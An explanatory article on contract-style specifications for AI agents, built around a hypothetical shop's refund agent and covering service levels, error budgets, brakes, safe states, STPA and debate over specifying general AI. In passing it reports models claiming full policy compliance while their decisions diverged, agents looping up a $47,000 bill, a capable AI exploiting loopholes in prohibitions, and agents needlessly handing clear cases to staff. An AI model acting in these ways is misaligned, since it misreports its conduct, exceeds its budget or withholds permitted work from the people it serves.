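# Contract-style specifications for AI systems: service levels, bounded scopes and safe-to-fail defaults

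## What a contract-style specification contains

A contract-style specification for an AI system sets out what the system must do, under which conditions, how often it may fail, what it may access or change, and what happens when it reaches a limit. Software engineers have long written contracts between the parts of a program, and companies that sell computing services write them with their customers. Several 2026 proposals apply the form to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them query a database, send a message or move money. Somebody has to recover the money when an agent makes a bad payment, whereas a reader can ignore a chatbot's bad answer.

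A *requirement* is a statement of what must be true in the world for the people affected, however the machine brings it about. For example, customers who are owed money get it back. A *specification* is a statement of what the system itself must do, in terms someone can observe at its boundary. For example, the agent refunds the price paid when a request meets the written policy. A *contract* is a specification in two parts: assumptions about the system's surroundings, and guarantees about what the system does if those assumptions hold.

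### The refund agent

In a hypothetical example, an online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds under a one-page specification. The shop receives 200,000 refund requests a year, and its owner tolerates at most 20 wrongful refunds, or one per 10,000 requests. A refund is wrongful if the shop's policy did not entitle the customer to it.

| Part | What it fixes | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | What the system may take for granted | The customer has logged in. Order and payment records are reachable and at most 15 minutes old. The policy on file is the one in force. |
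| Guarantee | What the system must do if the assumption holds | It pays a refund if the policy entitles the customer to one, and only then, and never more than the price paid. |
| Service level | How often it may miss the guarantee | At most 20 wrongful refunds a year in 200,000 requests. |
| Scope | The situations, tools, data, resources and authority within which it may act | Purchases from the shop's own site, up to $200 each. It may read orders and payments and write refunds, nothing else. Prohibited: paying any account other than the one that paid. |
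| Brake | What halts, slows or restricts it at a stated limit | Automatic payment stops when staff confirm 5 wrongful refunds within 30 days, or when payouts in one hour pass $5,000. |
| Safe state | The condition it goes into when it cannot continue within the specification | No money leaves. Open requests wait for staff, and customers learn that a person will answer. |

The assumption matters most when it is false. If the payment database times out, the agent has no record of a purchase, which is different from having a record that there was no purchase. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, makes this distinction a duty of the contract: when required evidence is missing or stale, the agent may only hold back or pass the case to a person, and must name what is missing. (Song's is a method paper with worked examples and no controlled experiment, so it is a source of good ideas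 more than of evidence that they work.)

The service level's *indicator* is the quantity measured, here wrongful refunds per request, and its *objective* is the target, one in 10,000. An *agreement* is a promise to another party to meet the target, with a remedy for missing it, such as compensation that the agent's supplier would owe the shop. The year's *error budget* is the amount of failure the objective permits, here 20 wrongful refunds. An agent that paid nobody would never use any of this budget, so Song also limits avoidable refusals and hand-overs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that owners should set the minimum acceptable results before the test runs begin, so that they can't adjust them to fit the agent's scores.

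A *prohibited action* is one that the specification forbids outright, so no error budget applies to it. For example, if the specification prohibits payments to strangers' accounts, a single such payment is a breach, even if the system makes no other error that year.

A mechanism for stopping an agent relies on a *trace*, the ordered record of what the agent did, chiefly its tool calls and their results. A *monitor* is a component outside the model that checks proposed or completed actions against the specification. If the monitor cannot complete a check on a payment, a system that blocks the payment *fails closed*, and one that lets it through *fails open*. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with no stopping mechanism, in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000.

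Other authors divide the contract differently. Song's has five parts: preconditions with the required evidence, the triggering request, a set of acceptable outcomes, a procedure for reaching a verdict, and an envelope of limits and absolute prohibitions. Ye and Tan, whose main worry is runaway spending, use seven: inputs, outputs, skills, resource budget, time limit, success criteria and termination conditions. Neither list has a separate entry for the state a system should leave things in when it stops, although one of Song's sample rules holds a product review as "pending" when the policy service is down. An agent that could stop halfway through paying people needs such an entry, though it hardly matters for one that drafts reports.

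### Why the specification has to come from outside the model

In a conventional program, a programmer writes the refund rule in code that other programmers can read. A language model acquires its behaviour when its developers adjust billions of numerical parameters to fit examples, so no line of it states the refund rule. The shop can put the policy into the prompt, the instructions that accompany each request, but the model may still misapply it. Song objects to using the prompt as the specification too, because anyone who edits the prompt to fix one case also changes the standard, and has nothing left to test the new behaviour against.

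Asking a model whether it complies is no substitute for testing it. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang and Hsu, 2026) reports 5,760 compliance tests in twelve regulated domains on three models, each given the same persona, memory and rules. Every model claimed to comply fully with the policy, but under pressure their decisions differed, markedly between some pairs of models and hardly at all between others.

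The same model also behaves differently from one run to the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models each task five times. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero where the model allowed it. Outcomes still varied, because rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server can change which word is chosen when the probabilities are close. Consistency stayed low for every model, including those from mid-2026. A useful measure is *pass^k*, the share of test cases on which the system succeeds in all of k independent trials. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every trial of every case has an expected pass^5 of 0.9⁵, or 59%.

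Rabanser and colleagues drew some of their tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model on these tasks. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. However, a language model judged the violations, and there were only 26 tasks, far too few to measure a failure rate as low as one in 10,000.

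The supplier then retires the model. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 public benchmark questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably changed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average on an instruction-following benchmark rose by 1.9 points, but 11.3% of the prompts became reliably better and 8.3% reliably worse. The same procedure flagged nothing when Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random, so noise is a poor explanation for these changes. However, they chose benchmarks on which the models were often unsure, and a refund desk with mostly easy requests would probably see smaller shares of reliable changes.

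Even a small share of new errors could exceed the budget. Suppose a new model wrongly pays one request in a thousand that the old model handled correctly. The shop would then make 200 wrongful refunds a year, ten times the budget, but the average score would barely change. The shop also can't count on an easy warning sign. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked at clues such as the model's confidence and found none that works everywhere.

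Weaker evidence suggests that a model's behaviour can change even when the supplier has not announced a replacement. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual check, describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests the supplier may have silently changed its infrastructure, but ordinary variation between runs would explain a single failure just as well. Either way, the shop can notice the problem only if it has written down what the agent was supposed to do.

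### Where the parts come from

The assumption and the guarantee come from *design by contract*, a method that the software engineer Bertrand Meyer built into his programming language Eiffel. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains the method with the example of a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but need not deal with packages that are too big, too heavy or unpaid. In software, the client is the code that calls a routine, and the courier is the routine. The *precondition* is what the caller must ensure, and the *postcondition* is what the routine must then deliver. An *invariant* is a property that an object must have when it is created and after every operation that outside code can call. For example, an account balance might have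 to equal deposits minus withdrawals.

A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a client who meets the stated obligations is owed the result, and the supplier may not add conditions afterwards. Under Meyer's rule for subcontractors, a replacement routine may accept more or deliver more than the original, but may never demand more or deliver less. A new model behind the same refund agent is in effect a subcontractor, and Xu and Wu's results are a reason not to assume that it will meet this rule.

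Song's adaptation turns preconditions into required evidence and proof of the caller's authority, postconditions into a set of acceptable outcomes, and invariants into prohibitions that software outside the model enforces. Meyer's rules about preconditions should not all carry over. If the precondition fails, his routine "is not bound to do anything", and he tells programmers not to check the same condition in both the caller and the routine. That is reasonable when the same team writes both pieces of code, but the refund agent can pay its callers, who are members of the public, and some may try to claim money they aren't owed. Its specification therefore needs an entry for what happens when a precondition fails, and checking the condition twice takes little extra work.

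Meyer treats every violation as a bug, so he sets no number for tolerable failure. That number comes from service-level agreements in computing. A hosting company that promises 99.9% availability over a 30-day month allows itself about 43 minutes of outage, and typically credits the customer if it exceeds that limit. For a system that will certainly make some mistakes, promising to keep failures within a stated limit is more honest than promising none.

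The approach to setting scope comes mostly from automated vehicles. Their developers define in advance the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the system may drive, and call these conditions its operational design domain. Good performance on dry motorways does not show that a car can handle a village street in snow. The refund agent's limits on shop, amount and tools similarly restrict where it may operate. Both sets of limits help only if something detects when a situation or request falls outside them.

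The idea of a safe state comes from fail-safe design, and the classic example is the train's air brake. Pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes released, so they come on if a hose bursts. This works without the engineers having to predict which hose will burst or when.

### Fail-safe and safe to fail

A system is *fail-safe* in this engineering sense if a failure leads to a harmless state. It is *safe to fail* if its designers expect failures and have arranged for each one to stay small, visible and recoverable. The phrases sound alike but have separate histories, and the people who coined the contrast used "fail-safe" to mean something else.

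*Fail-Safe vs. Safe-Fail Catastrophes* (Jones, Holling and Peterman, 1975) credits both terms to W.C. Clark, who came up with them at a 1974 meeting at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, where the three worked as ecologists and systems analysts. A fail-safe policy tries to prevent any failure, for example by building a dam strong enough for any flood, while a safe-fail policy accepts that failures will happen and tries to reduce their cost. The paper models a system's liability as the probability of a collapse multiplied by its cost, so a manager can reduce the liability by lowering either one.

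Better testing of the refund agent lowers the number of wrongful refunds. The $200 limit lowers what each one can cost and, with the annual budget of 20 wrongful refunds, caps the permitted loss at $4,000 a year. Without the limit, a single refund on a large order could exceed that.

Jones and colleagues drew on Holling's work on resilience, the capacity of an ecosystem to absorb shocks and persist. They suggested that occasional small disasters may keep a system flexible, as fires maintain grassland. Most owners of a refund desk would not go that far. But Jones and colleagues also proposed combining safe-to-fail and fail-safe design, with fail-safe design for the parts that people know and control best. That division suits an agent well. Software can block every payment to a stranger's account, so the shop should aim for no such payments. Whether a scratched lamp counts as "faulty" is a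 judgement that the agent will sometimes get wrong, so the shop should focus on keeping those errors cheap and easy to find.

The term "safe-to-fail" reached many readers through urban planning. In *From fail-safe to safe-to-fail*, Ahern (2011) took the idea of containing anticipated failures from Steiner (2006) and the idea of running small pilot projects as "safe-to-fail" experiments from Lister (2007). Both ideas draw on Holling's adaptive management of the 1970s. Ahern argued that cities should stop seeking one durable form and spread their risks, for instance by draining stormwater through many local sites instead of one central system. His essay illustrates these strategies with built projects but does not measure how well they work.

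### Meeting the specification and meeting the need

*Verification* checks that a system meets its specification, while *validation* checks that the specification meets the need. Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds for faulty goods within 30 days, and the specification counts the days from the order because that is the date in the database. A customer orders a lamp that takes five weeks to arrive, finds it broken and asks for a refund. The agent refuses promptly and gives the correct reason. The refusal passes verification because it follows the specification and adds no wrongful refund to the year's count. But the specification fails validation, because customers with broken lamps were supposed to get their money back. More tests against the same specification will never reveal this problem.

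Professional test-writers make this kind of mistake too. According to an audit that Rabanser and colleagues rely on, 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline part of τ-bench had errors, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous specifications. To get a perfect score, an agent would have had to do the wrong thing for the customer wherever the key was wrong.

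## From what people need to requirements that can be measured

The customer with the broken lamp didn't get a refund because the specification counted 30 days from the order instead of from the delivery. Requirements engineers, who work out what a system has to achieve before anyone builds it, can catch such mistakes early. They write out an argument that the specification, together with certain assumptions about the world, will give people what they need. Then they look for assumptions that might be false.

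### The satisfaction argument

The software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed this approach in the 1990s and set it out in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). According to Zave, the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements. Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) defines a specification as a restricted kind of requirement that contains enough information for a programmer to build the machine without knowing anything more about its surroundings.

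Zave and Jackson's argument has a short formula: D, S ⊢ R. D stands for the assumptions about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊢ means "entails", so if D and S are both true, R must be true as well. In a contract, D is the assumption and S is the guarantee. The requirements engineer Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, calls this a satisfaction argument, and adds that the statements must be consistent with each other. (Anything at all follows from a contradiction, so an argument that contains one proves nothing.)

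His example is an automatic handbrake. The driver needs the brake to come off when she wants to drive away, but no sensor can detect what she wants, so the controller releases the brake when the engine speeds up. This works only if the engine speeds up exactly when she presses the accelerator and she presses it exactly when she wants to leave. On a hot day the air conditioner can also speed up the engine, and the controller then releases the brake in a parked car while still meeting its specification.

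For the refund agent, a satisfaction argument about returned goods could look like this:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Requirement | A customer who returns an item in time and asks for the money gets the price back, once. |
| Specification | The agent pays back the price when the records show the purchase, a return in time and no earlier refund. |
| Assumption 1 | The person who is logged in is the person who bought the item. |
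| Assumption 2 | The records show a purchase or a return if, and only if, it happened. |
| Assumption 3 | If the records show no earlier refund, the customer has not had the money back. |
| Assumption 4 | When the agent pays, the money arrives. |

The third assumption is false in many shops. A customer can dispute a card payment with the bank, which may take the money back from the shop and return it. If the finance team tracks disputes in a separate system, the order record still shows no refund. If the customer also asks the shop for a refund, the agent pays it and the customer gets the money back twice. The second refund is wrongful, even though the agent followed its specification.

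Van Lamsweerde recalls a more dangerous case that Jackson often used. An Airbus A320 had a serious incident while landing at Warsaw in the rain, possibly because its braking logic relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if, and only if, the plane is moving along the runway. On a wet runway, a plane can skid on a film of water without its wheels turning.

To find such assumptions before an accident exposes them, van Lamsweerde suggests supposing that each one is false and asking what could make it so. The engineers break each cause down until an expert can judge how likely and how serious it is. For the third assumption above, the causes might include a bank dispute, a refund an employee made by hand, and a voucher from another branch. The shop can then ask its finance team how often each one happens, and either give the agent access to the missing record or change the rule.

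Some assumptions are about what people will do, and the machine can't enforce them. "Staff record every manual refund on the same day" is true only if somebody trains the staff and checks their records. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* gives the example of an autonomous infusion pump for intensive care. Clinicians have to take over when the pump fails, so they need regular practice to keep up their skills. Similarly, the refund agent's safe state, in which open requests wait for staff, works only if the shop still employs people who know how to decide a refund.

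### Starting from what must not happen

Unlike a satisfaction argument, which starts from an outcome people want, hazard analysis starts from the outcomes they want to avoid. It can reveal assumptions that nobody thought to write down. One widely used form is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to carry it out.

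STPA treats safety as a problem of control, because an accident can happen even when no part has broken. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction 2024*, gives the example of a spacecraft whose software, working as designed, disabled the thrusters in mid-air because it had wrongly registered a landing.

The analysis has four steps. In the first, the engineers list losses and hazards. Losses are the outcomes that people most want to prevent. A guide by Eclipse, an open-source software foundation, advises against naming a component or a cause in a loss, presumably because that would settle the answer too early. For the shop, the losses are paying money it doesn't owe, leaving customers without money they are owed, and exposing customers' private data. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. One hazard is that the agent can refund an order for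 which the bank has already returned the money.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. The agent sends payment orders to a payment provider and receives confirmations. Staff set the agent's limits and can stop it. The diagram would also show that news of bank disputes goes to the finance team but not to the agent.

In the third step, the engineers go through each action and ask how it could be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways, and each one that applies gives the engineers a constraint to write down:

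| How a payment can be unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not make it when it should | A customer returns a coat and hears nothing more | Every request ends in a payment, a refusal with a reason, or a hand-over to staff |
| The agent makes it when it should not | The bank has already returned the money | The agent checks for disputes before paying |
| The agent makes it too early or too late | The money goes out before the coat comes back | The agent pays for returned goods only after the warehouse confirms that they have arrived |
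| The agent stops too soon or carries on too long | The agent pays the same refund repeatedly | The payment provider rejects a second refund for the same item |

The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the agent might repeat a payment because the provider's confirmation got lost and the agent treated the silence as a failure. Telling the agent not to pay twice would be useless because it has no record that it paid the first time, so the provider has to block the repeat.

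In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kang and Hong (2026) propose using STPA in this way for language-model agents. They turn the resulting safety requirements into rules about where data may flow and in what order the agent may call its tools, so that software can enforce them. They prefer such rules to model-based safeguards, which make an agent more reliable but can't guarantee safety.

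The main drawback is the amount of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. Language models can help list these. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that language models were effective at working through a similar checklist, although people still had to review their output. The refund agent has only a few actions that matter, so its owner could do most of this by hand.

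### Deriving the limit of 1 in 10,000

STPA gives the shop a list of things to prevent, but no tolerable rate for any of them. Software can fully enforce some of the constraints, such as the ban on second refunds, but the owner needs a tolerable error rate for the agent's judgements about faulty goods. Van Lamsweerde warned that satisfaction arguments become much harder for requirements of the form "in at least X% of cases", and that engineers had little support for them. For the refund agent, simple arithmetic is enough to get started.

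The owner tolerates 20 wrongful refunds a year out of 200,000 requests, so the limit is 1 in 10,000. This limit covers every wrongful refund, including those caused by false assumptions. The share of requests that end in a wrongful refund is at most the share on which the agent breaks its specification plus the share on which an assumption is false. Suppose bank disputes alone cause 8 wrongful refunds a year. The agent may then make only 12 errors of its own, or about 1 in 17,000 requests. Showing the agent the dispute records would probably be cheaper for the shop than finding a model that meets this stricter limit.

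The choice of denominator can also mislead. Leaving overpayments aside, the agent can make a wrongful refund only when the customer isn't entitled to one. If that is true of 10,000 of the 200,000 requests, the agent may wrongly pay 20 of those 10,000, or 1 in 500. That sounds far less demanding than 1 in 10,000 of all requests, but it is the same limit. If word gets round that the agent is easy to fool and the number of such requests rises to 40,000, the same agent will make 80 wrongful refunds. The limit therefore also assumes a certain mix of requests, which the owner should write into the contract.

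### Using human performance as the standard

The owner chose the figure of 20 by asking what the shop could afford to lose. For many tasks nobody has such a figure. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, considers tasks that people can do but can't reduce to rules. For example, the requirement "return only images that contain stop signs" is easy to write, but nobody can write a rule that picks out exactly those images. Berry proposes specifying an AI for such a task by the measures people use to evaluate it, the values they will accept, and the facts about its use that justify those values. The justification often comes from how well people do the same task.

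Two of his measures are *recall*, the share of all correct answers that the AI finds, and *precision*, the share of its answers that are correct. In his example, 200 out of 1,000 photographs contain a stop sign. The AI returns 400 photographs, of which 190 contain one. Its recall is 190 ÷ 200, or 95%, and its precision is 190 ÷ 400, or 47.5%.

Whether that is good enough depends on the use. If people are collecting photographs to train another AI, they can check the 400 photographs and throw out the 210 wrong ones, which is faster than checking 1,000. In a self-driving car, where no one has time to check, the same precision would be dangerous because the car would keep braking for signs that aren't there and other drivers would run into it. For the car, Berry would accept an AI that at least equals people on both measures. He guesses that people reach about 99%, but says this still needs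 to be tested.

For the refund desk, a score of 99% would be far too low. Suppose 190,000 requests are justified and the agent pays 95% of them, or 180,500. If 99% of its payments were correct, it would also make about 1,800 wrongful ones, roughly ninety times the limit of 20. The owner should still measure how the staff perform before setting the limit. If they make 15 wrongful refunds a year, the agent would only have to do about as well as they do to meet a limit of 20, but it would have to do much better if they make 1,500.

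Berry's article argues from examples and reports no experiment. He concedes that the final decision will involve judgement, for instance when an AI narrowly misses one threshold and beats all the others.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, derived thresholds from an experiment with people. Their principle is that if a change to an image makes no difference to a person's decision, it should make no difference to the machine's. They altered photographs in eight ways, such as adding frost, blur or noise, and scored the visible change in each from 0 (none) to 1. About 2,000 people recruited online saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. Five people judged each picture.

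For each kind of change, Hu and colleagues estimated the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the original pictures. That point was 0.84 for frost but only 0.48 for shifts in colour. Up to that point, a machine must be at least as accurate on the altered pictures as on the originals. A second requirement, which has its own thresholds, is that the machine's answers should stay the same when the picture changes. Testers don't need to know the right answers to check this.

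None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though many only just missed. ResNet50, a standard classifier, was right on 99.53% of the original pictures and 99.08% of those with noise. One model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Another came second of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for consistency, a problem that could not have been seen from its accuracy score alone.

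The thresholds depend on the kind of image. On a set of low-resolution pictures the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84, so anyone with a different kind of image would have to repeat the experiment. The accuracy requirement is also relative. In a small example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier passes because it gets a third of the pictures right both before and after a change in brightness. A shop could borrow the method by rewriting refund requests with spelling mistakes, slang or insults until experienced staff start to decide them differently, and requiring the agent to keep its decisions steady over the same range. It would still need the limit of 1 in 10,000, because an agent that is consistently wrong would pass this test.

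### Keeping the requirements in order

The shop now has assumptions, constraints and a limit, and each will change as the policy, the records and the model change. Song's Agentic Behavior Engineering is largely a way of managing those changes. One of the contract's five parts is the procedure for judging what the agent did. The verdict can be pass, fail or indeterminate. An indeterminate verdict counts as a failure for any rule about safety or about when the agent should hold back. For a rule about quality, the testers exclude the case from the calculation and report it separately.

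Each rule has a fixed identifier, such as R03. If the owner retires a rule, nobody may reuse its identifier, so a two-year-old test still refers to the rule its author meant. Tests, software settings and monitoring records refer to the contract's rules by these identifiers, but the contract never mentions those tests, settings or records, so engineers can replace a tool without reconsidering what the agent should do.

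A *scenario library* turns the rules into concrete situations. It must include ordinary cases, borderline cases, missing records or services, and attempts to cheat. In one of Song's scenarios, the policy service for product reviews is down and a customer presses the agent for its best guess. The agent should say it can't retrieve the policy, then pass the review to a person. The scenario contains no test data or code, so the shop's refund experts could write scenarios like it before the engineers had built anything.

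Before the owner approves the contract, the engineers check whether real data can support it. They look at records to see what blank fields mean, how often the data arrive late, and which system is right when two disagree. They read the records with the agent's permissions, since an analyst may be able to see more than the agent can. They classify each piece of evidence the contract requires as available, derivable if the owner agrees, unavailable, or not yet verified, and anything not yet verified blocks the release. At the refund desk, this check might show that bank disputes appear in the payment records two days late, although the contract assumes the records are at most 15 minutes old. The owner could then pay for a faster feed, exclude card payments, or have staff decide those requests.

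The engineers who find such a problem aren't allowed to change the contract themselves. In Song's scheme, the business owner approves what the agent should do, with advice from experts. The lead engineer helps write the evidence requirements and maintains the scenarios and tests. A review sets the contract's status, so that its author can't approve it alone. A program that automatically improves the agent's prompt may never alter the criteria that determine its own score. These rules are easier to follow because each contract covers just one important decision and has one accountable owner.

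Neither of Song's two worked examples measures the method on a language model. One tests a small conventional program on three inputs, and the other describes a review-approval agent with figures that Song says are invented. It is still unknown how much the method improves an agent or what it costs. Song's suggested minimum is at least easy to try: one contract, 8 to 20 scenarios, tests for the software around the model, one repeatable test run, and records of which contract version was in force.

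### Can any specification list everything people care about?

Suppose the maker of an electric heater recalls it because it can catch fire. A customer asks for a refund on day 40, but the policy allows refunds only within 30 days. A clerk who had heard about the recall would probably pay or ask a manager, although the policy doesn't provide for either. The agent follows its specification and refuses the refund.

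Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that AI designers face a problem economists and lawyers have long studied. A contract is *incomplete* if it does not specify what to do in every situation, and contracts between people are usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete. The ideal is a *complete contingent contract*, with a clause for everything that could happen. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) restates the argument and notes that attempts to write such contracts produce complex and strange documents.

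People manage with incomplete contracts because courts, customs and a shared sense of what is reasonable fill the gaps. An AI system that pursues only the objective its designer wrote down has nothing to fill the gaps in that objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into AI that can connect an incomplete contract to the norms around it, as people do, rather than recommending longer objectives.

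Today's language models have been trained on much text about product recalls and ordinary decency, so they may fill gaps better than the systems of 2018. But an agent allowed to depart from the policy when it has a good reason may also do so without one. If it pays for a dangerous heater on day 40, someone will try to persuade it to pay for a perfectly good one on day 400. The shop wrote the specification partly to prevent that second kind of payment.

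A contract can include default rules for cases it doesn't cover. Song distinguishes three: the agent can hold back because evidence is missing, ask the customer to clarify the request, or pass the decision to a person. But a default works only if something detects that the contract doesn't cover the case. The heater appears to be covered, because the policy's limit is 30 days and it is day 40.

The owner can also amend the contract. After the first complaint, the shop adds a rule for recalled goods and issues a new version. By then, the first customer has already been refused a refund, and others may have given up without complaining. That is tolerable at a refund desk, where the shop can apologise and send the money late, but not where the first mistake can't be undone.

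Finally, the owner can reserve some decisions for people, such as any request that mentions fire, injury or a death in the family. This would probably have caught the heater case, but it takes staff time. Reserving 2% of requests leaves staff with 4,000 decisions a year, or 16 per working day. At 20%, they have 160 per day and can give each one less attention.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are right that a list of rules won't contain everything people care about. These replies show that a specification can still be useful, provided that its gaps lead to errors the owner can tolerate and correct. The $200 limit on each refund does much to keep errors tolerable, but there is no such assurance with an agent that has wide powers.

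### The dispute over specifying general AI

Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), the agent with the widest powers. AGI here means AI that could do what the most capable people do, including starting and running a company by itself. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, once worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and part of a solar probe. His essay replies to Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment. In 2022 Achiam urged researchers to write a specification, and pictured hundreds of pages of required behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for different applications.

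Byrnes's colleagues knew exactly what each product was supposed to do. For example, a sensor had to report a quantity every few milliseconds, within a stated margin of error, as long as its surroundings stayed within stated limits. They also understood the product well enough to predict its performance from its parts, and they tested whether measurements matched the predictions. Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AGI that runs a company, because the AGI would be valuable for doing things nobody had thought of. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, for instance, no one could have told him how to run a cloud computing business, because none existed.

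Byrnes argues against specifying only what the AGI must not do. If the AGI obeys the letter of the prohibitions, it will find loopholes however long the list is, and if it obeys their spirit, the list might as well be "Don't do bad things".

Both halves of the dilemma are weaker for a system like the refund agent. Obedience to the letter is less of a worry when software outside the model enforces the rules, because a payment system can reject other people's accounts whatever the agent says. A far more capable system might find another way around the restriction, which is Byrnes's point. An agent that follows the spirit of its instructions still has to be told that the limit is 30 days and not 45. Much of a specification consists of conventions like this, which an agent can't work out from good intentions alone.

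One reader of the essay suggested STPA as a middle way, since engineers would need to specify only the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible. Another pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for current models, which grow as the models improve. A third argued for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that this would be better than nothing, but compared it to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour when people are going to drive it fast in cold rain.

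He still thinks people will need something like high-reliability engineering, because AGIs that spread through the world and gain real power would have to work properly the first time. He thinks the specification would probably describe the AGI's motives instead of its actions, but says he does not know how to write one.

Byrnes is willing to believe that language models can reach 99.99%, the same rate as the refund agent's limit, on a specific task in a specific situation. He doubts that they would maintain that rate in unfamiliar situations. The shop has the same problem on a small scale. If it starts selling abroad, or fraudsters invent a new story, an agent that met the limit on last year's requests may no longer meet it.

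## Service levels: measuring behaviour and budgeting for failure

To notice that the agent no longer meets its limit, the shop has to count failures through the year and compare them with what the specification allows. It can borrow the method from site reliability engineering, which Google developed for running large online services. Reliability engineers decide in advance what happens when a service has used up its error budget, the amount of failure it is allowed.

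### What an error budget allows

An objective of 99.9% availability allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in 30 days, and the same arithmetic works for behaviour. If the shop's owner wants the agent to handle 95% of requests well, up to 5% can have a poor outcome, such as a wrong refusal, a needless hand-over to staff or a wrongful refund.

| Objective | Share that may fail | Budget for 200,000 requests |
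|---|---|---|
| Handle requests well | 5% | 10,000 poor outcomes |
| Make no wrongful refunds beyond the owner's limit | 0.01% | 20 wrongful refunds |
| Never pay a stranger's account | None | 0 payments |

The owner has to keep these budgets separate. If the shop counted wrongful refunds only as poor outcomes, the agent could issue 10,000 of them, 500 times the limit, and still meet the 95% objective.

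In site reliability engineering, a team with error budget left may release new features and take some risks. When the budget runs out, the team releases only repairs until the service is back within its objective. Song applies this to agents by setting separate budgets for needless hand-overs and other behaviour, and these budgets can block a release. If a release goes wrong, the owner rolls back the prompts, tools, knowledge and policy together, because a change in any of them can alter what the agent does.

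Stopping releases helps most when changes cause the failures, as they often do in ordinary software. An agent that misjudges scratched lamps will keep misjudging them at the same rate if engineers leave it unchanged. Once the refund agent has used up its 20 wrongful refunds, the owner therefore has to give it fewer chances to make another, for example by lowering the $200 limit or sending all claims about faulty goods to staff. The specification should name these steps in advance, since a busy owner in December will be tempted to raise the limit instead.

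The supplier can also force a change during a freeze by retiring the model. Song treats the replacement as a new release that has to pass the same tests as any other. If the replacement fails and the old model is gone, staff have to take over the requests.

The rate of wrongful refunds matters as well as the total. A budget of 20 a year averages fewer than two a month. The brake in the example specification stops automatic payment at 5 wrongful refunds within 30 days, a rate that would use up the year's budget in four months.

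### Why uptime and latency miss wrong answers

Companies that run online services usually watch uptime, the share of time the service responds, and latency, how long a response takes. Both can look perfect when the refund agent responds in two seconds but pays the wrong person. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites the Air Canada chatbot that gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. It also describes a hypothetical maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed.

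The shop needs to define wrong answers before it can count them. *Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems* (Santhanam, 2020) describes a defect in ordinary software as behaviour that departs from what its makers expected and usually wrote down. A machine-learning model has no such document, and its outputs are statistical, so an image classifier that sometimes labels a cat as a dog may be working as well as anyone could expect. A contract for the refund agent supplies the definition by stating when a refund is wrongful.

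Song sorts every run of an agent into one of five classes, checking for the most severe first:

| Class | Example at the refund desk | How the owner could treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action | The agent pays a stranger's account | No budget |
| Incorrect conclusion | The agent misreads the policy | Limited budget |
| Avoidable abstention | The agent hands a clear case to staff | Larger budget |
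| Appropriate abstention | The agent holds a request because payment records are down | Success |
| Correct resolution | The agent pays what the shop owes, or rightly refuses | Success |

The first three classes give the shop its main indicators: the prohibited-action rate, the wrong-conclusion rate and the avoidable-abstention rate. The owner of a refund desk should split wrong conclusions into wrongful refunds, which cost the shop money, and wrongful refusals, which cost the customer money. Only wrongful refunds count towards the limit of 20.

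Customers may complain when the shop refuses them a refund, but they will rarely report an undeserved $80 refund. Staff therefore have to check a sample of paid requests, including ones that nobody has questioned.

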